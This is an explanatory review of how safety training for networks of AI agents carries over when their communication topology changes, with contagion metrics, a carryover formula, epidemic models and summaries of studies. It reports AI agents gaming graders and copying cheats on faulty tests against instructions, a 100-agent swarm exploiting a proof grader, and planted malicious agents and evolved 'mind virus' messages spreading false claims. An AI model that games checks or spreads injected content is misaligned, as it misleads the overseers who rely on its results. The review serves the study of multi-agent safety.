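# Does multi-agent safety training carry over when a network of AI agents is rewired?

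## What is a communication topology, and what would it mean for safety training to carry over?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task by passing messages. Each agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a web browser. It reads messages and responds by writing its own or taking actions. The system's communication topology is the graph that specifies which agent receives messages from which. Some researchers train agents to stay safe when another agent sends harmful or false content, usually in one or a few particular topologies. Few experiments directly address whether this training still works after someone rearranges the connections, so the question is mostly open.

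### Four agents, five topologies

Suppose four agents, numbered 1 to 4, have to answer a user who asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia to clean a bathroom. It is not, because the mixture gives off toxic chloramine gas.

In a chain, agent 1 sends its answer to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and agent 3 to agent 4. In a star, agent 1 is the hub, and the other three exchange messages only with it. In a tree, agents report to the level above, with agent 4 reporting to agent 2, and agents 2 and 3 reporting to agent 1. In a complete graph, every agent sends messages to every other agent. In a random graph, a coin flip determines whether each of the twelve possible connections exists. One possible result is 1→2, 2→1, 2→3, 3→1, 4→1 and 4→3, in which agent 4 sends messages but receives none.

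*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how network shape affects safety, represents all of these as directed graphs. Each agent is a node, and an edge from agent i to agent j means that i sends its response to j. An adjacency matrix A records the same information in a square table, where A_ij is 1 if i sends to j and 0 otherwise. For the chain, A_12, A_23 and A_34 are 1 and the other thirteen entries are 0. An agent's in-degree is the number of agents that send to it, which is the sum of its column. The distance from one agent to another is the smallest number of edges a message has to cross.

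| Topology | Edges | In-degree of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | Distance from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 to agent 3, 2 to agent 4, no path to agent 1 |
| Star (hub is agent 1) | 6 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 to agent 1, 2 to agents 3 and 4 |
| Tree | 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 to agent 1, no path to agents 3 and 4 |
| Complete graph | 12 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 to every other agent |
| Random graph (the draw above) | 6 | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 1 to agents 1 and 3, no path to agent 4 |

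The last column matters if agent 2 is compromised, meaning that an attacker has manipulated it or replaced it with an unsafe model. Its false answer goes to one agent in the tree but to all three at once in the complete graph. An agent's position is its place in the topology, such as the hub of the star or last in the chain.

In Yu and colleagues' procedure, every agent first answers alone. Then, in each round, every agent receives the latest answers from the agents with edges into it and rewrites its own answer. Content can therefore travel at most one edge per round, so in the star a false claim from agent 2 needs two rounds to reach agent 3.

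Names for topologies are less standard than their mathematical definitions. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses "mesh" for agents that communicate peer to peer with no central coordinator. Such a network need not connect every pair of agents directly, as a complete graph does, so results for a "mesh" and a "complete graph" may not describe the same topology.

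The topology also doesn't determine the answer the user reads. That depends on an aggregation rule, which turns the agents' messages into one output. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which agents argue their way to an answer, puts majority voting at 46.4%, consensus at 20.6% and evaluation by a judge at 13.4%. In the voting scheme that *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes, the first agent's answer wins if the agents are still tied after the last round. This gives a compromised agent in that position an advantage that the graph doesn't show. Rules can also take past behavior into account. *MiniRep* (2026) studies rules based on reputation, where a malicious agent can answer honestly for a while and start attacking later.

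### Two ways to count failures

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of safety, and lower is better for both. Attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the system's final output is harmful. Contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point in a run, whatever the final output.

The attack success rate and the contagion rate can give very different results. Suppose the four agents are in a complete graph with a majority vote, and agent 2 insists in every round that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix. Agents 3 and 4 repeat the claim in round one, but they switch back in round two after reading agent 1's explanation of the gas, and the right answer wins three to one. The run counts as a failed attack, but its contagion rate is 75%, because three of the four agents, including agent 2, gave dangerous advice at some point. In a chain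 where only the last agent is compromised and its message is the output, the attack succeeds with a contagion rate of 25%.

Pan and colleagues observed the first pattern in a complete graph of three GPT-3.5 agents. When they gave one agent a malicious personality, they measured 0% attack success and 21.53% contagion. Training can also change one rate while barely affecting the other. On the chain, under the same attack, their smaller trained model cut attack success from 11.88% to 6.93%, but contagion only fell from 36.14% to 35.64%.

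Attack success may be a sufficient measure if the agents only produce text and the user sees only the last message, but not if they have tools. An agent with tools that was unsafe halfway through a run may already have acted, for example by sending an email. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, points out that private information can leak during a run even when the final answer looks fine.

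### Why training and deployment use different graphs

Safety training changes an agent's weights so that it refuses, discards or corrects harmful or false content, including content from other agents. Roughly, researchers run the whole system on a task with one agent compromised, score the result, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each run is called a rollout, and training requires many of them.

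*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, did this on a chain of three agents: an analyst, a solver and a verifier. The researchers chose the chain to simulate content spreading from agent to agent. They compromised one agent at random and inserted attack text into the responses of every agent after it. The defending agents, which shared one set of weights, earned +1 if the final response was safe and another +0.5 if it was correct.

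The computation required is probably a large part of why training doesn't use many graphs. Four agents have twelve possible edges and so 2^12, or 4,096, possible directed graphs (many of them the same shape with the agents relabeled). Six agents have more than a billion. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* that scoring one candidate graph takes a full, computationally heavy run of the system. Roles also limit which graphs are useful, since a verifier has little to do if it comes before the solver. The same paper observes that many working systems still use a hand-made chain, star or complete graph, so training on one of those is a reasonable place to start.

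The graph can change without any change to the model's weights. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helper agents by default mostly return their results to one main agent, so the graph is close to a star. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a user can change one setting to enable "teammates" that message each other directly. With that setting on, teams can form even when the user didn't ask for one. Claude decides how many teammates to start unless the user specifies a number, and teammates can join and leave during a session.

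Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature that lets Claude write a program to start and coordinate its own helper agents for each task, for example as a tournament with a judge. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* coordinates up to 300 sub-agents without predefined roles or a hand-made workflow. Yang and colleagues found that many safety tests keep the same agents and connections for the whole run, while deployed systems may add agents and reroute messages as they go.

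Some recent systems generate a topology for each query. *G-Designer* (2024) takes the question and the available agents and outputs a graph. The 2025 system of Jiang and colleagues starts from a noisy graph and removes the noise step by step, as image generators do with pictures. *Graph-GRPO* (Cang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose the edges. Messages flow only from earlier agents to later ones, so the four agents used on mathematics questions have 64 possible graphs. *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses from a codebook of 16 entries in 2.4 milliseconds. In *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each agent picks a communication action in every round, such as broadcasting to everyone or querying one other agent, so the graph can change in the middle of a run. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists six recent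 systems that decide the topology per query. A safety tester could plausibly cover 16 or 64 graphs one by one, but not a graph that changes every round. The reward in *Graph-GRPO* is based on correct answers, and the reward in *Agent Q-Mix* is based on correct answers and token use. Neither includes a term for harmful output.

### Measuring carryover

Carryover is the part of a safety gain from training on one topology that remains on a different topology. Write R(s,t) for the failure rate of agents trained on topology s and tested on topology t, and R(0,t) for the failure rate of the same agents on t before any safety training. The failure rate can be attack success or contagion, as long as it is the same one throughout. Then:

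carryover from s to t = [R(0,t) − R(s,t)] / [R(0,t) − R(t,t)]

The ratio divides the gain on t from training on s by the gain on t from training on t itself, with the same model, attack and amount of training. A value of 1 means that training on s worked as well as training on t, and 0 means that it had no effect on t. The ratio can also be negative, if training on s made the agents worse on t, or above 1, if training on s helped more than training on t.

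To compute this for several topologies, a researcher needs a transfer matrix, which is a table with training topologies as rows and test topologies as columns. The failure rates in this example are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on chain | Tested on star | Tested on complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Chain | 6% | 25% | 11% |
| Star | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Complete graph | 27% | 34% | 4% |

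Carryover from chain to star is (40 − 25) / (40 − 10), or 0.5, so half of the available gain carried over. From chain to complete graph, it is only (12 − 11) / (12 − 4), or about 0.13. The chain-trained agents still fail less often on the complete graph (11%) than on the star (25%), because the complete graph was safer to begin with. Someone who looked only at those two failure rates would wrongly conclude that the training transferred better to the complete graph.

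A low R(s,t) alone therefore does not show carryover, because it can come from the test topology, an easy attack or a base model that was already robust. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini without adding any safety training, and the malicious-personality attack had a 0% success rate on the chain, the tree and the complete graph. Carryover can also differ by direction. In the invented matrix, it is 0.75 from star to chain but 0.5 from chain to star, so measuring one direction is not enough to know the other.

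The formula closely resembles "performance gap recovered", a measure used in research on weak models that supervise stronger ones. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes it in the same form, as a ratio of two error reductions. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid when the baseline beats the supposed ceiling. Carryover is likewise meaningless if training on t brings no gain on t, because that gain is the denominator. The ratio is nearly as uninformative when the gain is small. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) computes it only where the gap is at least four standard errors. With 100 test runs per cell, the invented gap between 12% and 4% is only about two standard errors, and reaching four would take roughly 360 runs per cell.

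The matrix idea predates language-model agents. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports how well image classifiers trained against some kinds of attack resist others, across 32 attacks. For agents, the most informative columns are held-out topologies, on which the agents under test never trained. A separate set of agents must still train on each held-out topology t to supply R(t,t). Topology-varied training, which changes the topology from rollout to rollout, would add a row. The same calculations apply to a monitor, a separate trained model that reads the agents' messages and flags unsafe agents or runs, with its error rate as R.

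### What changes when someone rewires a system

Suppose an operator turns the four-agent chain, where agent 4 writes the final answer, into a star, where the hub, agent 1, writes it. This changes both the graph and the agents' positions in it. Agent 4 goes from last in line to one of three spokes, and agent 1, which received no messages from other agents, now reads messages from all of them. The aggregation rule also changes, because a different agent decides the final answer. If failures go up, any of these changes could be the reason.

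Roles alone can have a big effect. Hagag and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents 100 harmful web-browsing tasks, varying the division of labor while keeping the star topology and memory settings fixed. The system completed 3% of the tasks when the hub handed one action at a time to a single executor, and 38% when it split the work between two specialists. The attacker was a malicious user, not a compromised agent, so these results don't apply directly to hardened agents. But anyone comparing a star of specialists with a chain of generalists could easily attribute a difference caused by the roles to the topology.

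Yang and colleagues recommend varying one such dimension at a time where possible, and otherwise reporting which dimensions changed together. Some dimensions are easy to vary alone. Swapping agents 1 and 4 in the chain changes their positions but not the shape, and replacing "the last agent decides" with a majority vote changes only the aggregation rule. The graph is harder to change alone, because a complete graph has no last agent and a chain has no hub. A researcher can keep the same role instructions and the same vote in every topology, but changing the edges will always change some agent's position.

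## How does the shape of a network change what spreads through it?

Rewiring a system changes what each agent reads but not the agents' weights. An agent may receive more messages per round, be further from the source of a false claim, or lose the hub that used to check messages before they reached it. What spreads also depends on the number of rounds and the number of healthy agents that can send a correction.

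### Exposure and distance

When a compromised agent can send to more agents, more of them read its content in each round. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, isolated this effect with six copies of the model grok-4.3. Each copy answered fictional two-choice questions using a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers planted one false answer, gave it a stated reliability of 0.80, and counted how many neighbors accepted it. Over 36 questions, an average of 0.667 neighbors accepted it when each agent had two neighbors, 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five (the complete graph). A third of the exposed neighbors accepted the claim in all three networks, so the count rose because more agents saw it.

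In all 420 decisions the model followed the stated reliabilities, and two of the six private sources were less reliable than the false report, which explains the one-third figure. The test therefore doesn't show how gullible models are in practice. On 12 questions the researchers also let the claim spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbors, and 33% in both denser networks. The fifth neighbor made no difference because the claim had already reached every agent that would accept it.

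Distance tends to reduce spread, because each agent along the way has to adopt the content and pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to spread them further, using teams of six coding agents with one "infected" member. In one layout, that member could message everyone. In the other, it could message only a single agent, which could then message the rest. The ideas spread much less in the second layout. The researchers had used an evolutionary search to find wording that spread well in the first layout, but this attack carried over poorly to the second, where it mostly failed to get past the second hop.

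Ideas also change as agents relay them. When Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas down chains of up to ten hops, agents restated them in their own words, and many ideas lost their original meaning. One message about dependence on American technology became one about the software the agents were running on. But the share of agents that passed something on did not fall, so whether a long chain looks safe depends on whether researchers count only the original idea or anything that keeps spreading.

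Content can also get stronger as it spreads. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, where an agent passes an automated check without solving the task. The researchers trained small coding models to the point of cheating, then gave those models' submissions to other models as examples. They also arranged agents in chains, where each agent read the previous agent's submissions before writing its own code. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats from one agent to the next. But on tasks that a model solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it grew.

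The comments that justified the cheat also became more common and more persuasive along those Gemini chains. Hu and colleagues then let Qwen3-235B revise its answers to problems it had failed on the first attempt. It cheated on 15.8% of these problems after reading five examples from the original cheater, and on 82.8% after reading five from the sixth agent in the chain. Gemini is a much stronger model than the original cheater, so some of this increase may come from which model wrote the examples rather than the number of relays.

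### Hubs, rounds and corrections

A hub can pass bad content on to every other agent or stop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in systems built with common agent frameworks. In two star-shaped systems, the notice spread to all the agents when it started at the hub. When it started at a worker, it had to get past the hub to reach the other workers and usually didn't, so the infection rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other.

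*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper bound on how often a system fails with and without a hub that filters errors. Suppose n workers are each equally likely to make an error, and the system fails if any error survives. Without a hub, the system can fail up to n times as often as a single agent. If a hub catches 75% of the errors, that bound drops to n/4 times. The paper also cites error amplification factors measured in an earlier study, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. But error amplification may not predict performance well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found no clear link between one measure of it and performance across 260 configurations, after accounting for other system properties.

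Content moves at most one edge per round, so the number of rounds limits how much of the graph it can cross. A star protects its other spokes from a compromised spoke if it stops after one round, but not if it runs for five. Xie and colleagues saw the notice move down chains one agent at a time, but when agents broadcast to each other, it spread almost everywhere within three steps. Changing the topology can also change how long the agents talk. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, agents without a central coordinator averaged 26.1 turns and hybrid systems averaged 44.3, with the same total budget of reasoning tokens.

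More rounds also give healthy agents time to object, but the later they object, the more work has to be undone. When Xie and colleagues corrected the false notice at step 2, it had affected an average of 1.0 rounds of work, compared with 3.9 when they corrected it at step 6. Some of that increase is automatic, since errors have more time to accumulate before a later correction. Their explanation is that later work also builds on the error, so the correction contradicts more of what the agents have already produced.

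### The same training in two networks

As a hypothetical example, let q be the chance that an agent adopts bad content from a single exposure, and suppose safety training cuts q from 0.5 to 0.2.

In a four-agent chain where agent 1 is compromised, the bad content reaches the final answer only if agents 2, 3 and 4 all adopt it. If each agent adopts bad content it reads from one other agent with probability q, the chance of this is q^3. In a denser network, an agent might read the bad content from six other agents. If the exposures are independent, it resists all six with probability (1−q)^6, so it adopts the content with probability 1−(1−q)^6.

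| | Before training (q = 0.5) | After training (q = 0.2) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last agent in the chain, q^3 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 94% |
| Agent with six exposures, 1−(1−q)^6 | 0.984 | 0.738 | 25% |

The same trained agent produces a 94% cut in one network and 25% in the other. To get a 94% cut in the second network, training would have to lower q to about 0.01.

Carryover compares training on one topology with training directly on the other, so this difference is not a failure of carryover. If training on the dense network would also have brought q to 0.2, carryover is 1, even though the agent still fails there about three times in four. Carryover drops below 1 if the agent's q on the dense network depends on where it trained. For example, an agent that trained on a chain might learn to doubt one upstream message, but not six that agree. An operator who sees failures rise after rewiring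 therefore can't tell from that alone whether the training failed to transfer or the new network is harder.

### Where the example goes wrong

Real exposures aren't independent. Hu and colleagues showed models three, five or ten submissions from a cheating agent and measured how often the models then cheated on a different task. If each submission had the same independent chance of leading a model to cheat, we could calculate the rate with ten submissions from the rate with three. The middle column below shows the results of that calculation for their figures.

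| Model | Cheating with 3 examples | Expected with 10, if independent | Measured with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 91% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 98% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 28% | 40.9% |

The formula's prediction is roughly right for Claude Opus 4.7, too high for Gemini 3.1 Pro and too low for Qwen3-235B. Gemini may have had no reason to cheat on some tasks, however many examples it saw. For Qwen, the examples seem to have reinforced each other. A single q can't describe all three models, and adding connections would probably affect them differently.

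Research on human networks describes two extremes, simple and complex contagion. In simple contagion, one contact is enough to pass something on, as with gossip or a cold. In complex contagion, people need to hear it from several contacts before they adopt it. According to *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), long-range connections speed up simple contagion because they shorten paths, but they can slow down complex contagion if they connect groups through only a few independent paths. So the same rewiring could help a false fact spread through simple contagion and stop a risky behavior from spreading through complex contagion. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier evidence that beliefs can spread through networks of language-model agents by complex contagion, with agents changing their beliefs once enough neighbors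 disagree.

Agents may also respond to the share of their peers who hold a view and not to the number. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed agents the opinions of everyone else in the group and asked them to pick one of two sides. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, they found that one formula fitted nearly all the choices:

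P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the chance that an agent picks the first opinion, and m is the group's current balance, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). h is the model's own bias, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. With β = 2 and no bias, an agent picks the majority view 69% of the time when its peers split 60–40, and 92% of the time when they split 80–20.

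Under this formula, the majority's influence protects agents when the majority is right, but it can also keep a wrong majority in place. On one contested social question, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The group switched to the opposite view and kept it after the 35 were removed. On renewable against non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents changed the group's view only while they were present. Every agent in these experiments saw every other, so the results don't show how a sparser network would behave.

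Peers can also correct an agent, which the worked example leaves out. Suppose seven agents form a complete graph and only one is compromised, so each healthy agent reads one bad message and five good ones. If each good message has an independent 30% chance of undoing the damage (another invented number), a healthy agent ends up with the bad content with probability q × 0.7^5. That is 0.084 before training and 0.034 after it, compared with 0.984 and 0.738 in the same graph when all six peers send the bad content. Extra connections bring both exposures and corrections, so density alone doesn't determine the outcome.

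### Epidemic models and the reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarize spread with the reproduction number R, the average number of others that one infected individual infects. An outbreak tends to grow at first if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1.

In the simplest case, an infected agent messages k others and each adopts the content with probability q, so it infects an average of R = qk others. Equivalently, Papadopoulos and colleagues write that an idea that infects with probability p tends to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/p others. Training that cuts q from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers R by 60% in any network, but whether that ends an outbreak depends on k. With four recipients per agent, R falls from 2.0 to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, but with six, R falls from 3.0 to 1.2 and the outbreak still grows.

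Niu and colleagues add correction to this model. In their version, an agent can be susceptible, exposed to the claim, infectious (repeating it as true) or corrected, and a corrected agent that loses the correction becomes susceptible again. When all agents are alike and each has k neighbors, R = qτk, where τ is the total exposure that one infectious agent causes over one connection before it stops repeating the claim. Faster correction lowers τ, and checking claims before passing them on lowers q.

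Whether R rises with k depends on how much exposure each connection carries. If each connection carries the same exposure regardless of how many recipients a sender has, R rises with k. If each sender divides a fixed budget b among its recipients, each connection carries b/k, so k cancels and R = qb on any graph where every agent sends to at least one other. The first assumption is probably closer to most language-model systems, because an agent can send the same full message to ten others as easily as to one. The second may fit an agent that writes a separate message to each recipient and has a limited number of turns.

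Niu and colleagues checked these predictions in 21,000 simulated runs with 32 agents, counting a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents repeated the claim. With equal exposure per connection and q = 1/3, increasing the number of neighbors per agent from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the chance of an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%. With a fixed budget and q = 2/3, R stayed at 1.2, but the chance of an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% depending on the number of neighbors. The topology can therefore affect how far a particular outbreak spreads even when it has no effect on R.

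Many graphs have agents with different numbers of neighbors. Xie and colleagues handle this by tracking s_i(t), the chance that agent i holds the false claim at round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1−δ) s_i(t) + [1 − s_i(t)] × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

Here β is the chance that one message passes on the claim, δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round, and the product covers every agent j that sends to agent i. The last bracket is the exposure formula from the worked example, with β in place of q. This β is unrelated to De Marzo and colleagues' β. While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts growth if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix, the size of its largest eigenvalue. For the four-agent networks, ρ(A) is 3 for the complete graph, about 1.73 for the star, and 0 for the chain and the tree.

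A value of 0 means that the claim can't circulate in the chain, because no message returns to an agent that has already sent one. The chain still isn't safe, because the claim can travel from agent 1 to agent 4 and into the final answer. In the chain-like systems that Xie and colleagues fitted, the claim eventually reached 92% of the agents. A threshold for self-sustaining spread is therefore a poor measure of attack success in a network that passes each message along once.

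Their fitted values also suggest that susceptibility is not a fixed property of an agent. The best-fitting β was 0.92 for the chain, 0.67 for the star and 0.37 for the decentralized network. If β depended only on the agent, it should have stayed about the same. It may have varied because agents that read several messages give each one less weight, or because the systems' roles and instructions differed. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it.

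Hu and colleagues derive a version of R that accounts for honest solutions as well as cheats. Suppose a small fraction x of passing submissions are cheats, and each agent reads k submissions. The chance that an agent reads exactly one cheat is about kx, and it then cheats with probability θ. Most agents see no cheats and produce an honest passing solution with probability u. The new fraction of cheats is about (kθ/u)x, so R = kθ/u. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 for agents that solve 80% of their tasks and 1.25 for agents that solve 40%. This agrees in direction with their chain results, where cheating lasted longer on hard tasks. It also implies that an agent could become safer in a network by getting better at its tasks, without any safety training.

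Direct measurements of R are rarer. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that spread through agents' memories, counted infections and found early R values between 1.3 and 2.1 for the models it tested. Each value is based on only three runs and 19 to 30 early infections, and a single agent that infected 19 others raised one of the values. When a few agents cause most of the infections, the average is a poor guide to any particular run.

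*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports that, for six agents under attack, R is 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a complete graph and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. Jamshidi calculated R by adding up adoption probabilities, not by counting infections. The formula for those probabilities already includes a term for each agent's place in the graph, so the topology affects R by construction. The paper also gives an R of 0.34 for a single model working alone, which has no other agents to infect. These values are weak evidence about where the real threshold lies, and other studies rank the topologies differently.

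### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on contagion between agents, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions were not to write code around the tests, and to stop and report the problem if the agent couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

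When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked accepted or rejected. This made each team in effect a complete graph, because every agent could read every other agent's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

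In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence that only the teams had received, which told them that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Comparing teams that received the sentence with single agents that did not would have made an effect of the wording look like an effect of the network.

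The first accepted cheat an agent saw raised its cheating rate more than the next two combined. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rate rose from 17% with no accepted cheats in view to 58% with one and 68% with three. If each exposure had acted independently, the rate with three would have been about 89%. For gpt-4.1, the rates with zero, one and three were 9%, 86% and 94%. This pattern is closer to simple contagion than to complex contagion, and it suggests that cutting an agent's connections from six to three would do little to reduce its cheating if one of the remaining neighbors cheats.

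Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the acceptance. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method, and that a rejection removes only the permission. A hub that labels bad content but still passes it on may therefore be a weak filter.

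Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Over five rounds, each agent saw the previous submissions of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

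The 44% and 2% figures measure a neighbor's effect less cleanly than the team experiments do, because Vaid didn't control which neighbors cheated, apart from the planted agents. Some agents also cheated before any neighbor had. Seeing honest teammates fail may explain part of this. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, compared with none when the record was empty. The task mattered even more, as none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

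These networks came in two shapes, clustered and random, with the same number of neighbors per agent. An agent's neighbors were also neighbors of each other in the clustered networks, but rarely in the random ones. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. Simple contagion would predict a difference in this direction, but the experiment had little power to detect one, so the result is only a hint that shape matters when the number of neighbors stays fixed.

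Warnings had a clearer effect. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. In a team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. The effect also depended on a warning's timing and placement. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. A note in the record from an honest agent that had stopped and reported the problem made almost no difference.

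This affects what safety training should reward. An agent that silently refuses to copy a cheat protects only itself and the agents that depend on it. An agent that also warns others can protect everyone who reads its messages, and the shape of the network determines how many agents that is. The last agent in a chain has nobody to warn, so training there might teach it to refuse without teaching it to warn others. That is an inference, since Vaid didn't train any agents.

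Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All five OpenAI models cheated more after seeing one, as did two small open models. But Hu and colleagues found that, with ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 84.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 0.4%. The two studies used different model versions and different cheats, so neither supports a general ranking. Hu and colleagues also note that a low rate can mean that a model failed to recognize or implement the cheat, though this can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the fault every time.

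Some evidence suggests that agents can keep cheating after they are no longer exposed to it. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Disconnecting an agent from a bad neighbor may therefore not be enough to stop it from cheating if it keeps its conversation history.

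### A swarm of 100 agents

In most of Vaid's experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat, but nobody planted one in a Google DeepMind case study described in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). The company's researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in the proof-checking language Lean. The agents could use a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. Their instructions prohibited cheating, but only the automatic grader enforced the rule.

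In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let unproved conjectures pass. The system automatically added every passing submission to the library, so all 100 agents could soon study the exploit. Within 27 minutes, no problems were left. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter started auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

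The library acted as a hub that passed on whatever the grader accepted. It also presented each false proof as accepted work, the condition that produced the most copying in Vaid's teams. Still, 14% is far below Vaid's 94%. The DeepMind agents ran a different model, and they may have had less time to copy the exploit before the problems ran out. We can't tell how much the library contributed, because there was only one run and one way of connecting the agents. Vaid notes that the agents that objected had no tools to stop the exploit from spreading. They could warn the others but couldn't remove the false proofs from the library.

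## Which topologies are safest, and why do studies disagree?

No topology is safest in every study. Chains were safest in an experiment on false facts but least safe in tests with malicious code and biased advice. Stars ranged from safest to least safe, even within one paper. The agents in these experiments had only their base models' safety training and no training to resist other agents, so the results show where networks fail before such training.

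### An agent that argues for false answers

Yu and colleagues compared five topologies using six copies of GPT-4o-mini: a chain, a cycle (a chain whose two ends also exchange messages), a binary tree, a star and a complete graph. One agent had instructions to give a wrong answer, invent reasons for it, and keep trying to persuade neighbors that disagreed. The agents had ten rounds to revise their answers. The main measure was the average accuracy of the other five agents on 153 true-or-false statements, 127 commonsense questions and 113 math problems.

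Before reading any messages, the healthy agents judged about 94% of the statements correctly. After ten rounds, their accuracy was 84.2% in the chain, 80.4% in the complete graph, 78.2% in the cycle, 75.0% in the tree and 66.8% in the star. The chain also scored highest on the commonsense questions (65.4%) and the star lowest (53.5%). On math, all five topologies scored between 83.0% and 85.8%, with the complete graph first and the chain fourth. The math set had only 113 problems, so those differences are probably too small to support a ranking.

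The attacker's position explains Yu and colleagues' results better than the number of connections does. They conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable to misinformation, but the complete graph, which has the most connections, came second on the true-or-false statements. The paper's graph statistics match a star whose outer agents also form a ring, with the attacker at the hub. Yu and colleagues also put the attacker at the root of the tree and at one end of the chain, where messages run in both directions. Healthy agents were therefore an average of 3 steps from the attacker in the chain, 1.8 in the cycle, 1.6 in the tree, and 1 in the star and the complete graph.

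Accuracy on the statements falls in the same order, except in the complete graph. There, the attacker reaches everyone directly, but each healthy agent also reads four healthy neighbors, so the attacker writes a fifth of the messages that agent reads. In the star, an outer agent reads the attacker and two healthy neighbors, so the attacker writes a third. This larger share may be why the star did so much worse, although Yu and colleagues didn't vary it separately.

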